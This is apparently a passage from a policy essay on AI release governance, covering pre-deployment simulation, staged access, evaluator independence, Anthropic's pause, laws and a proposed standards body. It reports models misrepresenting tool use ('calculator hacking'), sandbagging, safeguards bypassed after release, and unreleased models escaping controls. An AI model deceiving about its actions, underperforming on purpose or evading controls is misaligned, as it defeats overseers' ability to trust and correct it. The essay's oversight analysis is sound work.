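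The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. However, researchers also applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the model that introduced this behaviour, and found that the method would have revealed the problem before release. A committee could reasonably trust the method to detect a new problem but doubt its estimate of how common the problem will be.

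Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated software differed from the real software. With a perfect copy, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering should help a lot.

Other limits are harder to remove. The main study left out business customers, users of OpenAI's coding tool, and developers who reach the models through its programming interface. It also simulated only one reply per conversation, but the failures staff saw in the long-running model could develop over many steps.

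OpenAI has tried to extend the method to agents. It used 120,000 records of employees' work with GPT-5.4 agents to simulate giving staff GPT-5.5. A separate language model imitated the agents' tools so that the agents couldn't affect any live system. A program used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones did little better than chance. A committee could run such a simulation before giving staff any access to a model.

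But the method depends on earlier releases. Old conversations show what people asked of an older model, and users may ask for different things once they discover that a new one can do more. Williams and colleagues also found signs that recent conversations give better predictions. A company that stopped releasing its best models would have to rely on conversations with weaker ones, which would gradually become less useful.

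Ordinary companies face a similar problem with their own simulations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its AI customer-service agents before customers use them. The bank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and these have exposed failed attempts to use tools and a faulty software configuration. But the simulation gives made-up responses when an agent tries to change something such as a customer's account, so the bank can check that the agent sent the right request, but not what its real systems would have done with it. Nubank therefore combines simulation with tests on real customers.

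### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos at first, offering it to people who defend computer systems before making it generally available. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a commentary on the model, calls this "differential access". It gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same help. Mythos was also very expensive to run, and Anthropic wanted to make it more efficient before releasing it widely. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei later listed the delay among the safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. It probably did, though a model is easier to hold back when it is too expensive to sell widely.

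Claude Fable 5 gave the public a model of the same class, with strong safeguards, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #172*. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious approach was justified, but adds that people apparently got past the safeguards shortly after the release. In June, the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend use of Fable and Mythos over national security concerns. It eased the restrictions about a week before 8 July, according to Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

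If the safeguards did fail that quickly, the failure suggests a weakness in relying on trusted partners as testers. Someone who defends a bank's network has good reason to see what flaws Mythos can find, but little reason to try to trick Fable into breaking its rules. A release to partners can therefore show how capable a model is without showing whether its safeguards will hold once the public can use it.

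GPT-5.6 also went to vetted partners first, but this time at the US government's request. Officials were worried about the model's ability to find security flaws, and OpenAI agreed to postpone the public launch. Holmberg reports that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and discussions with OpenAI's executives, and that the company scheduled the launch for 9 July. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access a long-term default because it "keeps the best tools" from people and businesses that need them.

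A voluntary federal process was taking shape at the same time. Developers could give the government confidential access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). Officials had earlier considered 90 days. Thirty days is enough to run many existing tests but might not be enough to build a new one if the model behaves unexpectedly.

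Both companies held their models back mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks. A delay helps with that risk because defenders can repair software in the meantime. It helps less with biological weapons, since nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in a month. For that danger, a committee would need better safeguards or a longer restriction.

### What external evaluators can see

External evaluators often get a model before the public does, but the company decides how much of it they can examine. OpenAI set out its terms in November 2025, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that are meant for the public or ready for release, and it provides more access when it thinks an evaluation requires it.

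OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of GPT-5 and some of its own test results. Organisations that tested for cyber and biological dangers could use the model with and without its safeguards. Several others could read the model's written reasoning.

An evaluator's conclusions depend on their access to the model. An evaluator who can test only the version with safeguards can't easily tell whether the model doesn't know an answer or is refusing to give it. One who sees only the final answers may miss sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Even thorough testing of an early version can miss a problem that later training introduces.

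Some experiments are too large for most outsiders to repeat. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to estimate how much harm malicious users could do with it, it asked outside experts to review the methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the work. Their recommendations changed the final experiment, but the reviewers were relying on evidence that OpenAI had produced and shared.

Evaluators also need OpenAI's permission to publish. They sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI says it reviews their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have published reports after such a review. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators and says payment never depends on the results, though an evaluator might still worry that unfavorable results would keep it from being invited back.

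Contract excerpts that OpenAI published with its terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. So if an evaluator finds something alarming in a model and OpenAI then decides not to release that model, the evaluator may need the company's approval to tell the public. This also makes the published reports harder to interpret, because when a report is missing, readers can't tell whether nobody ran the test or somebody ran it and couldn't publish.

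Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" inside the company (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). When Amodei proposed this in September, Sam Altman called it a great idea in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), but the assessors at OpenAI later got narrower access. Even so, people working inside a company can learn about models that never come close to public launch, which traditional pre-release tests would miss.

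### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced several restrictions that are easy to confuse.

| What Anthropic restricted | Why | What it was waiting for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models | Better classifiers |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Tests were still under way | More tests, and stronger monitoring and controls |
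| Pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model | It wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment | Enough progress by January, after a delay of at least six weeks |

Some early news reports conflated the first and last of these. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models remained available. The company had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, on 9 November.

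The pause on general release is the most useful of the three for testers because it depends on something they can measure, which is whether red-teamers can still get past the classifiers. The company has a reason to wait while they keep succeeding, and evidence for going ahead once they start to fail. An open-ended restriction would give testers a much less definite goal.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more powerful ones. The wait gives researchers time to examine the model before it can influence its successors, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

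Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also described the six-week training delay as "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), they estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait, they expect it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from a model with a lot of uncertainty, but the reasoning about continued research is sound.

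Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that a listed company can't afford to announce a delay.

### Does keeping a model internal make it safe?

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while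 others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

Both companies are debating a proposal to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent outsiders from tricking the models, and the public could still benefit from the models' work.

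Anthropic's spokesperson disagreed that this would be enough, telling Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face breach supports this view, since the models responsible were unreleased. Restricting a model to internal use protects against misuse by the public, but it offers little protection against a model that escapes its controls. It also deprives the company of evidence from ordinary users and makes the company's claims harder for outsiders to check.

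According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin complained in October that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, and Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. In his November essay, though, Amodei proposed requiring companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin to train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. He also wants the government to be able to block internal use, as well as release, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

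Lifland expects disputes over how to judge the risk, but still supports giving the government this power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the dangers of their own work. Without such a law, Anthropic decides whether to give more of its staff access to its restricted model.

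## Ways to keep review strict without discouraging tests

### Compulsory tests, and rewards for extra ones

The simplest way to prevent skipped tests is to make certain tests compulsory and block the launch if a result is missing, just as if it were bad. Drug regulators work this way, and OpenAI comes close with its automated evaluations.

To prevent low-effort tests, the list of required tests has to specify each test's subject and the effort it requires, including the number of trials, the tools the model gets and the hours of red-teaming. An "inconclusive" result should count as missing until someone repeats the test. A fixed list is easy to enforce for automated tests, but it goes out of date.

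A committee can reward teams for running tests that aren't on the list, whatever the results. US drug law has a precedent for this. Companies used to have little reason to test medicines on children, because doctors could already prescribe them to children after tests on adults. In 1997 Congress offered six more months without generic competition to companies that carried out the children's studies regulators requested, even if the results were bad. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that companies had agreed to about four in five requests for drugs still under patent. About 87% of the drugs that earned the extension got important label changes.

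That reward was expensive because patients and insurers paid higher prices for longer. An AI company could offer a cheaper reward, such as extra computing power or an earlier place in the review queue. The committee would have to approve the design of each test in advance. Otherwise, teams would collect rewards for easy tests.

### Testers outside the launch team

Compulsory tests do little good if the people who run them want a particular answer. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements.

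Under the old arrangement, many readings fell just below the legal limit when the true emissions were above it. Auditors working under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much each change mattered.

An AI company could pay for tests from a budget that the launch team doesn't control, keep testers' bonuses separate from launch dates, and have another group repeat one test in ten. Banks already separate the people who validate models from those who build them.

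The main drawback of separating testers from a model's builders is the loss of expertise. Drawing out a model's full ability is difficult, and testers who never talk to the builders may do it badly. A reasonable compromise is for testers to work alongside the engineers while someone outside the launch team decides the testers' pay and promotion.

### Review graded by risk, with fixed reply times

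Grading projects by risk reduces the delays that lead teams to avoid a committee. Some finance review boards already do this and approve low-risk models almost instantly.

Exempting a few harmless projects can make review of the others much faster. In the simplest queueing model, a committee that can review *c* projects a week and receives *a* projects a week takes an average of 1/(*c* − *a*) weeks per project, including the wait. If it can review 10 and receives 9.5, the average is two weeks. If it stops reviewing three harmless projects a week, the average drops to about two days, because it has enough spare capacity to recover from a busy week.

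Teams will have a reason to describe their projects as harmless, so the committee should also check a random sample of those it exempts.

Fixed reply times make review more predictable but can put pressure on reviewers. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for its decisions on new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. Even so, it would be risky to let a frontier model launch because its reviewers ran out of time.

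It would be better to set a deadline for the committee's first reply, in which it must approve the model, refuse it or name the evidence it still needs. If the committee misses the deadline, a low-risk project could go ahead, while a high-risk one would stay blocked and the delay would be escalated to senior management. The company may have to hire more reviewers to meet the deadline.

### Protection for people who report problems

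Aviation shows unusually clearly that the consequences of reporting a mistake affect whether people report it. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that let aviation staff report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment, though deliberate harm remained an offence. Danish air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and in the first year after the change they filed 980. The number of mistakes can't have risen 65-fold, so most of these problems must previously have gone unreported.

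An AI company could promise to penalise employees for hiding faults but never for finding them. It also needs a way for staff to report faults without going through the launch team, similar to the channel Anthropic has for complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer. Without one, staff have good reason to doubt the company's promises. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

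Protected reporting takes time, because somebody has to read the reports and many will be false alarms. It also depends on staff knowing that something is wrong, so it can't replace the tests.

### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that internal auditors who report to the board could find risk management practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. This would help directors who currently learn about testing mainly from executives.

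Schuett also notes that audits slow a company down, that executives can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. The last is a serious problem in AI, where few people know what a good evaluation looks like.

Other industries provide some support. Matthew Ege found in 2015 that US companies with more competent and objective internal auditors had less misconduct by managers. This doesn't prove that the auditors prevented misconduct, since honest managers may also be more willing to hire good auditors.

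Auditors would be most useful for testing if staff had to register each planned test before running it and record why they dropped any. The auditors could then compare the register with the computing logs and with the reports that reached the committee. This would also give laboratories evidence, which they now lack, about whether strict review discourages optional tests. Staff might keep their doubtful ideas off the register, so they should have to give a reason for dropping a test but not have to defend the decision.

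### METR's review of Anthropic's safety claims

Outsiders may not trust internal auditors, because they still work for the company. External review of safety claims is meant to address this, and METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic shows how much such a review can achieve.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. In its own *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely. It also expected its safeguards to stop much of the remaining harm.

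Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

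These conclusions are compatible. A model that can't carry out a catastrophe is fairly safe even if nobody understands its goals, but this reassurance disappears once the model becomes capable enough. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods matters because a favourable result means little if a dangerous model would have got one too. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the risk is low, and that Anthropic's methods give a reassuring answer 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After a reassuring answer, the reader should be only about 84% confident. If the methods gave a reassuring answer only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the figure would be about 97%.

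The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A company that shows outside reviewers more can get a harsher review for it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed problems it didn't have to reveal, including a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. If reviewers criticise disclosed faults but ignore missing evidence, they discourage disclosure in the same way that a strict committee can discourage testing. They can avoid this by treating each gap in the evidence as a reason for doubt, much as a committee treats a missing test.

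### Whether the reviewers are independent

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees now work inside Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

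Better access for evaluators has made the published evidence less complete in one respect. METR's evaluators saw extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up their own work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred, but readers have to trust its judgement on points they can't check.

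Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some staff from AI labs. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

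METR called the report inadequate while Anthropic held a veto, which is decent evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. But they still depend on it in an important way if they need its permission for access.

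External review has led to changes in Anthropic's documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's revised version of it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. It's less clear that review has changed a decision about a model. The October review appeared 97 days after the cutoff for the models it covered, too late to stop anyone from using them.

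Faster reviews would need more evaluators and clearer claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment tests, for example, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants more of the evidence made public before people rely on audits. METR has taken a step towards comparison in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

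### What three sets of rules require

A company can end a voluntary review whenever it likes, but it can't opt out of a law as easily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all deal with companies' internal decisions.

| Rules | Internal governance | Internal use | Whistleblowers | Status in early December 2026 |
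| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, describe the governance that puts it into practice, and follow it | The framework must cover risks from internal use, and the state gets regular summaries of the company's assessments | Protection for staff who manage the most serious risks, and an anonymous channel inside large developers | In force since January 2026 |
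| RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No special protection, so staff rely on general employment law | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code | Companies that sign must assign responsibility for oversight, risk management and assurance | Testing starts during development, but the duties centre on models for the EU market | Companies promise not to retaliate and to remind staff of their rights every year | Voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the law behind it since August 2026 |

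SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain how they review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, so the state could learn about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 even if the company never releases it.

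The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to their superiors. Large developers must update anonymous reporters every month and inform directors and officers of the reports at least every quarter. But a contractor or an engineer on another team who finds the same danger may have to rely on more general laws.

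The EU Code does the most to protect testing. Companies that sign it agree to give risk assessors enough independence and to set incentives that encourage unbiased assessments. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

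None of these rules requires a company to give its safety committee a veto. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while public bodies check their claims. This keeps the law flexible, but a company can comply by following its own weak framework. Illinois has adopted a similar approach. The state laws may change, because Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that, according to Mowshowitz, would override significant parts of them.

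### Does legal force make promises vaguer?

If a company can be fined for breaking its published framework, its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. A company that promises testers 20 working days and gives them 19 has clearly broken its promise, but a breach is much harder to prove if it promised only "adequate" time.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their legal compliance documents from their main safety policies. OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Nathan Calvin criticised the compliance framework for containing no binding commitments on internal deployment.

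Both omissions fit the worry well, since they concern powers or duties that a company might not want a court to enforce. But OpenAI's legal document demands more than its voluntary policy in some respects. It includes tiers for the risk of losing control of a model, and requires the company to record why it accepted a risk.

Voluntary policies have also weakened without legal pressure. Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it keeps separate from its compliance document, and cited competition rather than liability as the reason. A separate legal document might protect the fuller policy, because the company can keep ambitious promises in that policy without risking a fine for breaking them. Staff and the public then have to hold the company to those promises themselves.

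The size of the fines is probably not the main concern in California, where the maximum is $1 million per violation. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for repeated violations, and the EU can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A public finding that a company broke its safety rules could do further damage anywhere.

Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to state a few things, such as who decides on release, who can overrule that decision and how long testers get. A company couldn't then gain an advantage by leaving these out. But Congress or a state legislature would find it hard to update technical details as quickly as models change, so the requirements should mostly concern people and procedures.

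### Common standards among rivals

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

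The organisers of SAFA, a proposed AI safety organisation, had first wanted the federal government to have a role. The White House considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Report: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic move to set up an AI safety organisation"), which summarises The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices and certify auditors. The organisers had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, which is partly the job of a centre in the US Commerce Department.

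Common standards could ease the pressure to cut testing short. Suppose three companies each value two more weeks of tests at $50 million. Waiting costs a company $20 million if its rivals also wait, but $100 million if they launch first. A company that expects its rivals to launch first will rush, although all three would be better off if they all waited. A shared minimum test period solves this if each company trusts the others to keep to it.

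That trust needs enforcement, because a company might gain even more by launching while its rivals wait. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the organisers modelled SAFA on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. But under the September plan, SAFA would have no comparable government supervisor, and a company that disliked a ruling might leave.

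The September plan also left Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though the standards could cover them if their models became capable enough. Until then, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face competitors not bound by a shared minimum test period. Some people in the industry worried instead that the standards would hinder smaller competitors, especially those that publish their models' weights.

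李 reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive and one of the three people who reviewed Anthropic's report, was on a list of possible scientific advisers. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but METR's reviews would be harder to present as independent if she also advised a body set up by the companies METR reviews.

The reported plans focus on tests before release. The three companies also compete to use their newest models for their own research, so a standard that didn't cover internal deployment would not slow that competition.
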